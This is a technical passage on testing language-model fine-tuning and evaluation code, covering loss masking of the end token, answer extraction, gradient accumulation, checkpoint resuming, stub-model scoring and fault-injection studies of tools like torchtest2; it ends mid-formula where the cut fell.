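A chat model signals that its reply is finished by producing a special end token. It learns to do this only if the training loss counts that token. Programs usually exclude a token from the loss by labelling it −100. They do this for the user's question and for padding, the filler that makes all conversations in a batch the same length. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used fine-tuning tool, the trainer uses the end token as padding if the tokenizer has no padding token. The test therefore gives the end and padding tokens the same ID.

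```python
IGNORE = -100
END = PAD = 2

def test_labels_include_the_end_token():
    labels = make_labels(question=[11, 12], reply=[21, 22, END], length=7)
    assert labels == [IGNORE, IGNORE, 21, 22, END, IGNORE, IGNORE]
```

A natural first version pads the conversation and then ignores every padding token:

```python
def make_labels(question, reply, length):
    labels = [IGNORE] * len(question) + reply
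    labels += [PAD] * (length - len(labels))
    return [IGNORE if t == PAD else t for t in labels]
```

The test fails because the fifth label is −100 instead of 2. The last line has removed the real end token along with the padding. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids using the end token as padding for this reason, since the model would never learn when to stop. Sharing the token is harmless, though, if the code ignores padding by its position and not by its value:

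```python
def make_labels(question, reply, length):
    padding = length - len(question) - len(reply)
    return [IGNORE] * len(question) + reply + [IGNORE] * padding
```

In *What Broke & Why*, a book on training language models with one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends a looser check, which asserts that the mask includes at least one token. Verma added it because a model's chat template can lack the markers that the library uses to find the replies. The mask is then empty, but the loss still looks plausible. The faulty `make_labels` would pass this check because it still counts two of the three reply tokens. However, the check needs no known answer, so it can run on every batch of the real run.

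The unit test uses made-up token numbers, so it can miss a problem that occurs with real models. The token that ends a reply in the chat template may differ from the one the tokenizer treats as the end of a text. Hugging Face gives a small Qwen model as an example where the researcher has to set the right token by hand. A short integration test can cover this by running one real conversation through the real tokenizer and template, turning the counted tokens back into text, and comparing the result with the reply plus its end marker.

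The extractor needs a test with a reply that mentions more than one option.

```python
def test_extractor_takes_the_stated_answer():
    reply = "The answer is B. Option C is tempting, but it ignores friction."
    assert extract(reply) == "B"
```

The first version takes the last capital letter from A to D that stands alone, on the theory that models put their conclusion at the end:

```python
def extract(reply):
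    letters = re.findall(r"\b[A-D]\b", reply)
    return letters[-1] if letters else None
```

It returns "C". The corrected version looks for the wording that the prompt requested:

```python
def extract(reply):
    stated = re.findall(r"answer is ([A-D])\b", reply)
    return stated[-1] if stated else None
```

This version still takes the last match, so that a model can correct itself. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses the same rule for the same reason, and separately records replies that contain several different answers. The rule wrongly returns C for "The answer is B. It is a mistake to think the answer is C." *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) also looks for an explicit declaration first, but otherwise takes the most frequent letter. Under that rule, "I would choose B. C is tempting, but C ignores friction" would probably count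 as C.

No rule handles every reply correctly, so the researcher has to choose one and record the choice in tests. When the rule fails on a real reply, the researcher can add that reply to the test file as another case before changing the pattern.

### Integration tests: one training step, two micro-batches, one checkpoint

A training step combines a model, a loss and an optimizer. For a small enough model, the researcher can work out the whole step by hand. Take a straight line y = wx + b, the points (1, 3) and (2, 5), and a start at w = b = 0. The mean squared error is

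L = ½[(w + b − 3)² + (2w + b − 5)²]

which is (9 + 25)/2 = 17 at the start. The gradient is −3 − 10 = −13 for w and −3 − 5 = −8 for b. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore moves to w = 1.3 and b = 0.8. The predictions become 2.1 and 3.4, and the loss falls to (0.81 + 2.56)/2 = 1.685.

```python
xs, ys = torch.tensor([[1.], [2.]]), torch.tensor([3., 5.])

def line_at_zero():
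    model = torch.nn.Linear(1, 1)
    torch.nn.init.zeros_(model.weight)
    torch.nn.init.zeros_(model.bias)
    return model

def test_one_step_by_hand():
    model = line_at_zero()
    opt = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.1)
    assert train_step(model, opt, xs, ys) == approx(17.0)
    assert model.weight.item() == approx(1.3)
    assert model.bias.item() == approx(0.8)
    assert train_step(model, opt, xs, ys) == approx(1.685, abs=1e-5)
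```

The first version of the step looks harmless:

```python
def train_step(model, opt, xs, ys):
    loss = ((model(xs) - ys) ** 2).mean()
    opt.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    opt.step()
    return loss.item()
```

The loss of 17 is correct, but the test then fails because the weight is 1.2 instead of 1.3. The model returns its predictions as a column, while the targets are a flat list, so PyTorch subtracts every target from every prediction and averages four squared differences instead of two. Replacing `model(xs)` with `model(xs).squeeze(1)` fixes it. Without the fix, training would continue smoothly until the model predicted 4, the average of the targets, for both points.

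The loss alone would not have exposed the fault on the first step, so the test also has to check the updated weights. It uses plain gradient descent because the size of each step then depends on the size of the gradient. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size. On the first step this leaves little more than the sign, so Adam would move w by 0.1 whether the gradient was −13 or the faulty −12.

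The next test covers the averaging problem from the description of the training pipeline. One micro-batch has 2 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0, and the other has 8 tokens with a mean of 1.0. The correct loss is (8 + 8)/10 = 1.6, while averaging the two means gives 2.5. To check the update as well as the loss, the test replaces the model with a single parameter c, initially 1, that multiplies every token's loss. The gradient is then also 1.6, and one update with a learning rate of 0.1 should move c to 0.84.

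```python
def test_every_token_counts_once():
    c = torch.nn.Parameter(torch.tensor(1.0))
    token_losses = lambda batch: c * batch
    batches = [torch.full((2,), 4.0), torch.full((8,), 1.0)]
    opt = torch.optim.SGD([c], lr=0.1)
    assert accumulate(token_losses, opt, batches) == approx(1.6)
    assert c.item() == approx(0.84)

def accumulate(token_losses, opt, batches):
    opt.zero_grad()
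    total = 0.0
    for batch in batches:
        loss = token_losses(batch).mean() / len(batches)
        loss.backward()
        total += loss.item()
    opt.step()
    return total
```

This version returns 2.5. The corrected one counts the tokens in all the micro-batches before the loop starts and divides each micro-batch's summed loss by that total:

```python
    tokens = sum(batch.numel() for batch in batches)
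    ...
        loss = token_losses(batch).sum() / tokens
```

The two micro-batches must have different numbers of tokens, because with five tokens in each, both versions would return the same loss. The second assertion catches another fault, in which only the first micro-batch's gradient reaches the optimizer. The program would still report a loss of 1.6, but c would be 0.92. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found both faults in widely used training software, as described in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*.

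A researcher who relies on a library still needs this test for a custom loss function. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains that its trainer passes this function the number of prediction targets in the whole batch. If the function doesn't accept that number, the trainer divides by the number of micro-batches instead, so the loss is again an average of micro-batch averages.

Moving from one GPU to two adds another complication, because training software normally averages their gradients. *SpecOPD* (2026), which describes a multi-GPU training method, gives an example in which one GPU has a summed loss of 0.1 over 1 token and the other has 2.7 over 9, so the correct loss is 2.8/10 = 0.28. To offset the averaging, each GPU has to double its sum before dividing by the total of 10 tokens. This gives 0.02 and 0.54, which average to 0.28.

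The last integration test interrupts a run and resumes it. Most optimizers carry information from one step to the next, so a checkpoint must save that information along with the model's weights. The test uses gradient descent with momentum, which adds 0.9 times the previous update direction to the new gradient. The first step is the same as before and reaches w = 1.3. The next gradient for w is −4.1, and adding the momentum term gives −4.1 − 0.9 × 13 = −15.8, so the second step should reach w = 2.88.

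```python
def new_run():
    model = line_at_zero()
    return model, torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.1, momentum=0.9)

def test_resuming_continues_the_same_run(tmp_path):
    model, opt = new_run()
    train_step(model, opt, xs, ys)
    save(tmp_path / "checkpoint", model, opt)

    model, opt = new_run()
    load(tmp_path / "checkpoint", model, opt)
    train_step(model, opt, xs, ys)
    assert model.weight.item() == approx(2.88)
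```

If `save` and `load` handle only the model's weights, the resumed run starts without momentum and reaches 1.71. The test passes once they also save and restore the optimizer's state. With plain gradient descent, which keeps no state between steps, the test would have passed even with the incomplete checkpoint. Hugging Face's trainer restores the model, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule when resuming a run, but it also has a separate command that saves the model for later loading.

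The test uses the same two points at every step, so it cannot show whether a resumed run continues with the right data. A second version with numbered examples could check that the resumed run uses each remaining example once.

### A training run with a known result

The system test for training needs a problem with an exact solution, like Teschner's rod. The line from the integration tests, y = 2x + 1, would be a poor choice because faulty code can reach it too easily, as with the linear temperature profile. The line passes through both points, so training would reach w = 2 and b = 1 even if the program gave one point far more weight than the other.

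A better problem uses a language model so simple that its best parameters are known. The model ignores the conversation so far and gives each token a fixed probability. Training it to the lowest loss makes each probability equal to that token's share of the tokens counted in the loss. The data consist of two conversations with the same two-token question. One reply is Y followed by the end token, and the other is seven Ns followed by the end token. Only the ten reply tokens should count, so the best probabilities are 0.1 for Y, 0.7 for N and 0.2 for the end token.

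```python
def test_training_learns_the_known_shares():
    Q, Y, END, N = range(4)
    data = [([Q, Q], [Y, END]), ([Q, Q], [N] * 7 + [END])]
    model = FixedProbabilities(vocabulary=4)
    fine_tune(model, data, micro_batches=2, steps=1000, lr=1.0)
    shares = model.logits.softmax(0).tolist()
    assert shares == approx([0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7], abs=0.01)
```

Here `fine_tune` is the project's own training function, with gradient descent as the optimizer and one conversation in each micro-batch. Each fault in the table would change the result and make the test fail.

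| Training code | Y | N | End token | Question token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ignores the end token | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Averages the micro-batch means | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Uses only the first micro-batch's gradient | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Counts the question too | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The last row assumes that the first token of a conversation never counts, since a language model has nothing to predict it from.

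A tiny transformer can train on the same data and, unlike the simple model, use the context. Y and N should each have a probability of 0.5 after the question, because each follows it once. Every later token is predictable, so the lowest possible loss is 2 ln 2 / 10, or about 0.139. If the program averages the micro-batch means, Y gets four times the weight of the first N because its reply is a quarter as long, and Y's probability rises to 0.8. These results also depend on the model using its context correctly, which the simple model cannot test.

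### Stub models with known scores

The system test for scoring uses four stub models: one that is always right, one that is always wrong, one that always answers A, and one that guesses at random. Each question is an addition such as 17 + 25, with one correct sum and three wrong ones. The data file lists the correct option first, so the program has to shuffle the options before showing them.

The always-right stub should compute its answer from the prompt. If it copied the letter from the answer key, it would match the key even when the key was wrong.

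```python
def always_right(prompt):
    a, b = map(int, re.search(r"(\d+) \+ (\d+)", prompt).groups())
    letter = re.search(rf"([A-D])\) {a + b}\b", prompt).group(1)
    return f"The answer is {letter}."

def test_stub_models_get_their_known_scores():
    questions = additions(1000)
    assert evaluate(always_right, questions, repeats=4) == 1.0
    assert evaluate(always_wrong, questions, repeats=4) == 0.0
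    assert evaluate(always_a, questions, repeats=4) == approx(0.25, abs=0.041)
    assert evaluate(guesser, questions, repeats=4) == approx(0.25, abs=0.041)
```

The tolerance of 0.041 is the band of three standard deviations for 1,000 random guesses. The program shuffles each question's options once and then asks the question four times. The first version of the shuffle forgets to update the key:

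```python
def shuffled(options, rng):
    order = rng.sample(options, k=4)
    return order, "A"
```

The always-right stub scores about 0.25, because the correct option stays in first place for only a quarter of the questions. Returning `"ABCD"[order.index(options[0])]` as the key fixes this. The function makes a new list because shuffling the original in place would repeat the mistake in Teschner's vector class, and the first option in each question might no longer be the correct one when the second stub ran.

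Each stub misses some faults that another catches.

| Scoring code | Always right | Always wrong | Always A | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shuffles the options but not the key | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Never shuffles | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Looks for the key's letter anywhere in the lower-case reply | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Counts the best of four attempts | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

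The fourth fault arises because "the answer is" contains the letter a, so every reply counts as correct when the key is A. Only the random stub reveals the last fault, because the other stubs give the same answer on all four attempts. The random stub's expected score is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68.

*InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a similar procedure for its 18 scoring programs. Its developers ran known solutions and checked that the scores matched the published ones. They also submitted trivial answers, such as the same label for every item, and checked that these scored appropriately lower. The comparison with published scores is a stronger test than any that uses a stub, because it involves real solutions. But checking that trivial answers score lower than good ones can miss many faults, including the last two in the table, since 0.44 and 0.68 are both below 1. Where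 the researcher can calculate the exact score, the test should require it.

All four stubs give readable answers, so a fifth is useful for testing how the program scores unreadable ones. Suppose it answers 600 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly, and writes nothing for the other 200. Its accuracy is 0.60 if unreadable replies count as wrong and 0.75 if the program leaves them out. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* uses both conventions, the first for ordinary accuracy and the second for some other rates. Either can be reasonable, but a model that often fails to give a readable answer looks much better when those replies are left out.

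A researcher can also run stubs through the software used for real evaluations. METR, which evaluates AI systems, registers a mock model alongside real ones in its local evaluation set-up.

### The run that has no known result

Teschner's system test is very close to the job the solver was written for, so it can double as the user test. The fine-tuning project's system tests are much further from its real job, because they use a model with a few parameters or no model at all, and the researcher chose both problems because the answers were known. The accuracy of the full-size model is the research finding, and the researcher can't predict it from any of the tests above.

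The real run can also fail in ways that the small runs cannot. It may use lower numerical precision, run out of memory and drop long conversations, or load a different tokenizer from the one in the tests. The merged system-and-user test therefore has to be split again, so that the small runs with known answers are checked automatically and a person examines the real run.

Some of that examination can use specific checks, such as keeping Verma's mask assertion on throughout training. Before the next stage of training begins, Verma also requires the model to produce readable output when generating freely. In this project, the researcher could compare how many replies hit the length limit before and after fine-tuning. A sharp increase would suggest that the end token had dropped out of the loss. Each check rules out a particular cause of a wrong final score without establishing that the score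 is right.

### The order of the tests

The researcher needs a score for the original model before training anything, so the scoring tests come first. The stub test is a good starting point because it covers the whole scorer, and it can keep failing while the researcher writes the extractor and the shuffle. The training tests then follow the order of the pipeline. The times below are rough estimates for a laptop and exclude the few seconds PyTorch may take to load.

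| Order | Test | Layer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stub models | System | Under 1 second |
| 2 | Extractor | Unit | Under 1 millisecond |
| 3 | Labels with made-up tokens | Unit | Under 1 millisecond |
| 4 | Labels with the real tokenizer | Integration | A few seconds |
| 5 | One training step by hand | Integration | About 10 milliseconds |
| 6 | Two micro-batches | Integration | About 10 milliseconds |
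| 7 | Save and resume | Integration | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 8 | Known shares, simple model | System | About 1 second |
| 9 | Same data, tiny transformer | System | 10 to 30 seconds |
| 10 | Real model on ten questions | Manual check | Minutes |

For comparison, *torchtest2* reports a median of 1.0 second per check on a laptop with real model architectures. The first eight tests are quick enough to run after every edit, especially if the scoring tests are in a file that doesn't load PyTorch. Inspect Evals has a ten-second threshold for marking a test as slow. By that rule, the transformer test would run only before a real training run, along with the ten questions.

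## Fault-injection experiments: which checks notice which bugs in model code

Each fault in the fine-tuning project came with a test designed to catch it. To find out how many other faults the tests would catch, a researcher can plant bugs in the working code, one at a time, and run the tests after each. This is called fault injection, or mutation analysis, and each faulty version of the code is a mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if every test passes.

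Deleting `opt.zero_grad()` from `train_step` makes no test fail. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous one unless the program clears it first, which this line does. The test of a hand-calculated training step still passes because it checks the weights only after the first step, when there is no earlier gradient to add. For the second step it checks only the loss, which the program computes before the update. The save-and-resume test also passes, because it builds a new model between its two steps. Asserting that the weight is 1.71 after a second step would catch the bug, since without the line it is 3.01.

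In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) tested a program that checks published results against their raw files. The program had 114 tests and 112 statements that could reject a set of results. Hill deleted each of these statements, and for 75 of the 112 deletions, every test still passed. Fixing four known bugs and adding an example of each to the tests changed the number of deletions caught only from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119, because the fixes added seven rejecting statements, mostly untested, and left the old ones unchanged. Writing a test for each missed deletion raised the number caught to 112 of 119. A later run on 143 altered versions of the program took less than six minutes on an Apple M4, so one person could easily do the same for a scorer.

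Deleting lines cannot reveal a missing check, which was the cause of one of Hill's four bugs. It also cannot reveal the comma fault in the arithmetic example, because the scorer has no line that removes commas to delete.

### Why a mutant needs a healthy counterpart

After the four fixes, Hill at first got a score of 119 out of 119. Two tests were already failing on the unmodified program, so the test run failed for every mutant, whatever Hill had deleted. The tool now starts only if all tests pass on the original code.

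Checks on neural networks can also fail on good models. In *torchtest2*, Grzegorz Gwardys planted a bug in 103 models by leaving the last layer out of the optimizer. An older set of checks failed on every one of these mutants, but it also failed on 18% of the healthy models. Gwardys therefore counts a detection only if the healthy model passes, which reduces the older checks' detection rate from 100% to 82%. As a control, he also tested mutants that change nothing. torchtest2 would have raised a failure or a relevant warning on 32 of 101 of these harmless mutants, but comparing them with the healthy models left no new failures and only two new warnings.

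The same control works when the scorer is a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) starts from 134 correct programs and plants a single defect in a copy. Other copies get an edit that doesn't change the program's behavior, such as replacing `i++` with `++i` in a loop header. A good judge should lower its score for the defect but not for the harmless edit.

### Earlier checkers and rules of thumb

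Practitioners have long had informal checks for training code. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 advice on training neural networks includes looking at the loss before training starts. Another common check is to overfit a single batch, which means training repeatedly on the same few examples to see whether the model can memorise them. The original torchtest, also from 2019, automated four checks, including one for whether a training step changes every parameter.

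In *TFCheck*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) automated a longer list of checks for TensorFlow. One rule requires the average parameter update to be between about 0.01% and 10% of the average parameter size. Their later tool, TheDeepChecker, runs checks before, during and after training. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), they tried it on planted bugs and on 20 real faulty programs.

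### Eighteen checks on one batch

torchtest2 needs only a model and one batch of data. It runs 18 checks and then restores the model to its earlier state. Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in the 103 models, which came mainly from three widely used libraries, and fixed problems in the tool that these models exposed. Gwardys then froze the tool and ran it on 191 models from families it had never met, chosen with a fixed random seed before any run. Fifteen of the 17 kinds of bug appear in this second experiment, which had 2,561 mutants.

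The experiment also measured four simpler practices: torchtest (2019), a training monitor, an overfitting test and a smoke test. The monitor checks 100 training steps for symptoms such as exploding gradients. The overfitting test required the loss on one batch to fall by at least 10% within 100 steps. The smoke test required only that one training step run and give a finite loss. For a selection of bugs, the table shows the percentage of mutants that each caught among the unseen models.

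| Planted bug | torchtest2 | 2019 torchtest | Monitor | Overfit one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer lacks the last layer | 94 | 76 | 87 | 2 |
| Learning rate is zero | 94 | 76 | 87 | 96 |
| Gradients are not valid numbers | 94 | 76 | 87 | 100 |
| Training changes a frozen layer | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of an input's features never reach the model | 98 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Model ignores the attention mask | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
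| Model mixes samples in a batch | 61 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weights start ten times too large | 16 | 3 | 29 | 0 |
| Dropout stays on during evaluation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All 15 kinds | 78 | 40 | 48 | 22 |

The smoke test caught 0%, as expected, because the bugs were chosen not to cause crashes. The score for dropout is zero because torchtest2 reports that problem as a warning. If new warnings count, it caught 70% of the dropout bugs and 90% of all the mutants.

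The overall rates depend heavily on which bugs are in the catalogue. The 2019 checks caught 76% of the mutants for each of seven kinds of bug, all of which stop some or all of the model from learning properly. They caught at most 3% for each of the other eight kinds. On the first seven kinds alone, torchtest2's lead would narrow to 94% versus 76%. Its main advantage is that it covers faults the older practices don't test for.

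### How four of the checks work

The **optimizer coverage** check is probably the most useful one for fine-tuning. An optimizer updates only the parameters it is given. If a researcher creates the optimizer and then gives the model a new output layer, that layer keeps its random starting weights. The check catches this without any training by comparing the optimizer's parameters with the model's trainable parameters.

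**Batch independence** means that the output for one example should not depend on the others in its batch. To test this, torchtest2 replaces the first example with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. This also works for text, where a check based on input gradients would not work because token IDs cannot vary continuously.

This check found a real bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used timm library. The model cuts each image into windows and is meant to give each window a summary of the image it came from. With two images of two windows each, the windows came from images 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code supplied the summaries in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, so the second and third windows received a summary of the wrong image. The model's raw scores, whose average size was 0.21, changed by up to 0.010 depending on the rest of the batch.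 A comparable model's scores changed by at most 0.0000001, so rounding does not explain the difference. A researcher who evaluated GCViT with two batch sizes could have got two different accuracies, neither of which looked wrong.

torchtest2's **input dependency** test checks whether each input affects the output. It uses gradients for ordinary numbers. For tokens and attention masks, it moves each example's values to the next example in the batch and reports a problem if no output changes. An attention mask marks which tokens are padding, so a researcher writing this check by hand needs conversations of different lengths, because otherwise the masks are identical and moving them changes nothing. Among the unseen models, the check found three in Hugging Face's library (YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant) that did not use their masks, so padding altered their predictions.

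A simple version of this check also caught a fault in a real research project. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes a faulty conversion of the OLMo-3 language model that left one attention weight unfilled. The check requires different prompts to produce different internal activations, and it failed because the activations were identical to the last bit. The project now runs this check before every experiment of that kind.

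The **initial loss** check compares a classifier's loss before training with ln C, the loss from assigning equal probability to each of C classes. An untrained classifier's loss should be near this value, and a much higher loss means that it assigns high probability to wrong classes. The check fails for a pretrained output layer, which has already learned to favor some answers, and Gwardys recommends skipping it in that case. A released language model should start far below ln C on ordinary text, so the check gives no usable target for most fine-tuning of language models.

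### What overfitting one batch misses

If a model can memorise a batch, training is changing enough of its parameters to affect its output. Testing for this therefore catches a zero learning rate or a loss disconnected from the model, but it can miss the many other faults that still let a model memorise a few examples.

A test that trains repeatedly on one fixed batch can miss a model that ignores its attention mask and so treats padding as text. The padding is the same at every step, so the model can learn the right answers with it included. The test can also miss code that mixes examples together, because each example always has the same neighbours and the model can memorise the mixture. Both bugs cause errors when the padding or the neighbours change, which never happens in this test. The test usually passes even if the optimizer omits the last layer's parameters, because the other layers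 can adapt to that layer's random initial weights.

The 22% may understate what a careful practitioner would catch, because the loss had to fall by only 10%, whereas people who follow the rule usually try to get it close to zero. A stricter threshold could catch more of the faults that slow learning, but not those that leave memorisation intact.

### False alarms and running costs

torchtest2 had passed its own test suite before Gwardys first tried it on the 103 real models. It then raised failures on 21 of them, most of which came from mistakes in the checks. After repairs, the number was four. On the unseen models the frozen version raised a failure on 11 of 191, or 6%. Gwardys examined these and three more that failed with other random seeds. Eight of the 14 reports were correct, five were false alarms, and one came from shrinking the model for the experiment.

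Someone who writes such checks for fine-tuning is likely to make similar mistakes. For example, a check that every trainable parameter changes after one step can fail on a correct model that uses LoRA, a popular method that trains pairs of small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. LoRA normally starts one matrix of each pair at zero, so the other's gradient is exactly zero on the first step. torchtest2 avoids this problem by treating a zero gradient as a warning and a missing gradient as a failure. Before relying on a new check, a researcher can also run it on a model known to work.

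The median check takes a second, but checking a GPT-2 model with 91 million parameters took six seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for one training step. Models with 210 million or more parameters did not fit in the laptop's 8 GB of GPU memory, so the researcher may need to check a version of the model with fewer layers. Pretrained weights don't seem to make the tool less effective. It caught 86% of planted bugs in 29 pretrained models and 79% in the same models with random weights.

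### Most real silent bugs were out of reach

The results for real bugs are much less favourable. Gwardys took all 28 PyTorch entries with reproduced code from a collection of bugs based on Stack Overflow. Thirteen crashed visibly, and six were questions rather than bugs. Of the nine silent bugs that remained, only three were in code that a model tester can examine, and torchtest2 flagged all three.

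The second source was the public collection of 18 silent errors from TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from correct training runs and checks new runs against them. Again, only three were within reach. Gwardys reproduced two of them, and torchtest2 gave a warning for both.

Only six of the 27 real silent bugs, or 22%, were of a kind that torchtest2 can detect, and its 78% detection rate does not apply to the other 21. Neither collection is a random sample of what goes wrong in a one-person project. Several of the TrainCheck errors, for example, involve training on many GPUs, which a lone researcher may never do. But others could happen to anyone, such as the missing `zero_grad()` from the start of this section, an accuracy computed on arrays of mismatched shapes, or a data processor that returned only the first item of each batch.

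This supports the template more than the tool. Short tests with hand-calculated answers suit the code around the model, and a researcher who is fine-tuning usually takes the model itself from a library. torchtest2 takes a few seconds and is still worth running when the researcher changes the model, such as by adding an output layer, freezing part of it or altering its attention.

### How far to trust planted bugs

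Gwardys built torchtest2, chose the bugs, programmed the competing checks and judged which alarms were false. Freezing the tool before the second experiment protects against tuning it to particular models, but it could still have been tuned to particular bugs, because the unseen models received the same kinds of bug as the earlier ones. Gwardys also wrote 20 small programs with typical mistakes, and torchtest2 flagged all 20. It had no means of detecting six of the nine silent Stack Overflow bugs, which suggests that its detection rate depends heavily on the choice of examples.

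The usual argument for planted bugs is the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch most complex ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested a version of this on 86 real faults. They trained each original, mutant and faulty model five times. For each test input t, K(t) is the share of trainings in which the original model got the input right and the altered one got it wrong. The coupling between a mutant m and a real fault f is

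C = Σ min(Kₘ(t), K_f(t)) / Σ Kₘ(t)

where both sums run over all test inputs. An input that exposes the mutant in four of five trainings and the real fault in two adds 0.4 to the top and 0.8 to the bottom. A value of 1 means that every input that exposes the mutant is at least as likely to expose the real fault. Bugs planted in the code or data before training had significantly stronger coupling than changes made to a finished model. This is mildly encouraging for torchtest2, whose bugs are in place before training. But Ahmed and colleagues measured how test inputs expose faults in trained classifiers, which is some distance from how a check exposes faults in code.

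A larger benchmark of real bugs would not automatically give a better estimate than Gwardys's 27. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) checked 305 supposedly real faults from five collections to see whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all these conditions. After loosening the conditions for some faults, they tried to reproduce 90 and succeeded with 49.

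### Looking for bugs in the training curves

Measurements from the whole training run, which can also reflect faults outside the model, were only a weak guide to faults in *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026). Jahan recorded 14,227 runs of 59 small programs from Stack Overflow, with 27 types of planted change, and kept only the faults that had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Jahan then used classifiers to detect faults from 30 measurements per epoch (one pass through the training data), including losses, gradients and weights. On programs the classifiers had not seen before, the best balanced accuracy was 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. For faults in layers, optimizers and regularization, the typical loss curve was close to that of a healthy run.

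In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) planted 4,096 faults in transformers, the newer type of network behind current language models. They fine-tuned each faulty model alongside a healthy copy, repeating every pair with five random seeds. They counted a fault as having an effect only if the faulty copy did worse all five times, which has a 1/2⁵, or about 3%, chance of happening if the fault has no effect. By this standard, 82% of the faults changed the final score in models that classify text, but only 55% did in models that generate it. Some of the remaining faults may be harmless, and others may do damage too small to detect with five pairs of runs. A researcher who trains only once is even less likely to notice such damage.

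Two existing monitors with fixed rules were bad at detecting the faults that did change the score. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.28 to 0.48. Half of the runs in this comparison were faulty, so calling every run faulty would have scored 0.67. Unless most of their alarms were false, the monitors missed more than half of the faults. The comparison is a little unfair, since the monitors were not designed for transformers.

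Jahan and colleagues trained their own detector on measurements from inside each part of the model, and it scored 0.83 to 0.91. It also detected eight of the 11 real faults they reproduced. Building the benchmark took about 27,000 GPU-hours, even though no model had more than 125 million parameters, so a researcher working alone could not repeat the work for a new kind of model.

A much quicker check might have caught one of the eight. A function in Hugging Face's Diffusers library merged three layers into one for speed but left the old layers in place. LoRA then attached its matrices to the old layers, which the model no longer used. The run finished normally, and the only visible sign was that fine-tuning did not change the model's behaviour. Parameters that the model doesn't use get no gradient, not even a zero, so checking for missing gradients after one step should expose the fault.

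## Faults found in real training code

Records of real faults better reflect what a researcher will encounter than fault-injection experiments, which cover only the faults someone thought to plant. Some records also include which test first exposed each fault.

### Where silent errors start

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) identifies 77 reproducible silent bugs from 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a deep-learning library. In one report, a user trained a model to 100% accuracy, saved it and immediately reloaded it. The reloaded model's accuracy was 50%, although the program still printed a loss of zero.

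All 77 bugs were in the library, but Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, studied 88 silent errors with known causes from every level of training, from the researcher's script down to the hardware. (This is a different Jiang from the one behind TTrace.) User code and the training framework each accounted for 32% of the errors, mathematical routines and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. The mistakes in user code included creating the optimizer before changing the model, and resizing images to 1,024 pixels instead of 224.

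The user's share is probably higher in a one-person project. Seventy of the 88 cases came from the issue pages of software repositories, where people mostly report faults in the software itself. A researcher who finds a mistake in their own script usually fixes it without reporting it.

The 8% figure understates how much compilers matter to a lone researcher, because switching on PyTorch's compiler to speed up a model takes one line of code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of high-priority PyTorch bug reports and found that in 57 of the 296, a compiled model silently gave wrong output. One such bug kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging. Five automatic bug-finding tools together detected only 33.8% of the compiler bugs in a benchmark. A lone researcher has an easier task than these tools, because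 only one model matters. Running a batch with and without the compiler and comparing the losses and gradients will often show whether that model is affected.

### References from outside the code under test

Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking training runs, has a separate check for each part of a run. Wen and colleagues don't let any check take its reference from the code under test. The reference may be a file from the model's official release, a published recipe, a result worked out on paper, an independent calculation, or the state of the run at the moment of saving. The main checks are these:

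| Part of the run | Reference | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Official chat template and tokenizer | Every token and label matches |
| Loaded weights | Original checkpoint | Exact match |
| Resumed run | State right after the save | Match to the last bit |
| Exported model | Original checkpoint, after one step at a learning rate of zero | Match to the last bit |
| Loss and optimizer update | Recalculation in higher precision | Match apart from rounding |
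| Gradients of one step | The model's own published code | Error within four times the noise |
| Whole run | Published recipe | The run follows the recipe and stays stable |

The system takes two precautions against checks that pass too easily. Before loading a checkpoint, it fills every parameter with NaN ("not a number"), so any parameter the loader skips is still NaN afterward. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, the check also runs on a copy of its input with that fault added, and it passes only if it detects the fault in the copy.

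The gradient check needs the most mathematics. It runs one training step in the framework and the same step in the model's published code, on a CPU and in 32-bit precision. For each group of parameters, such as those of the attention layers, it computes the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

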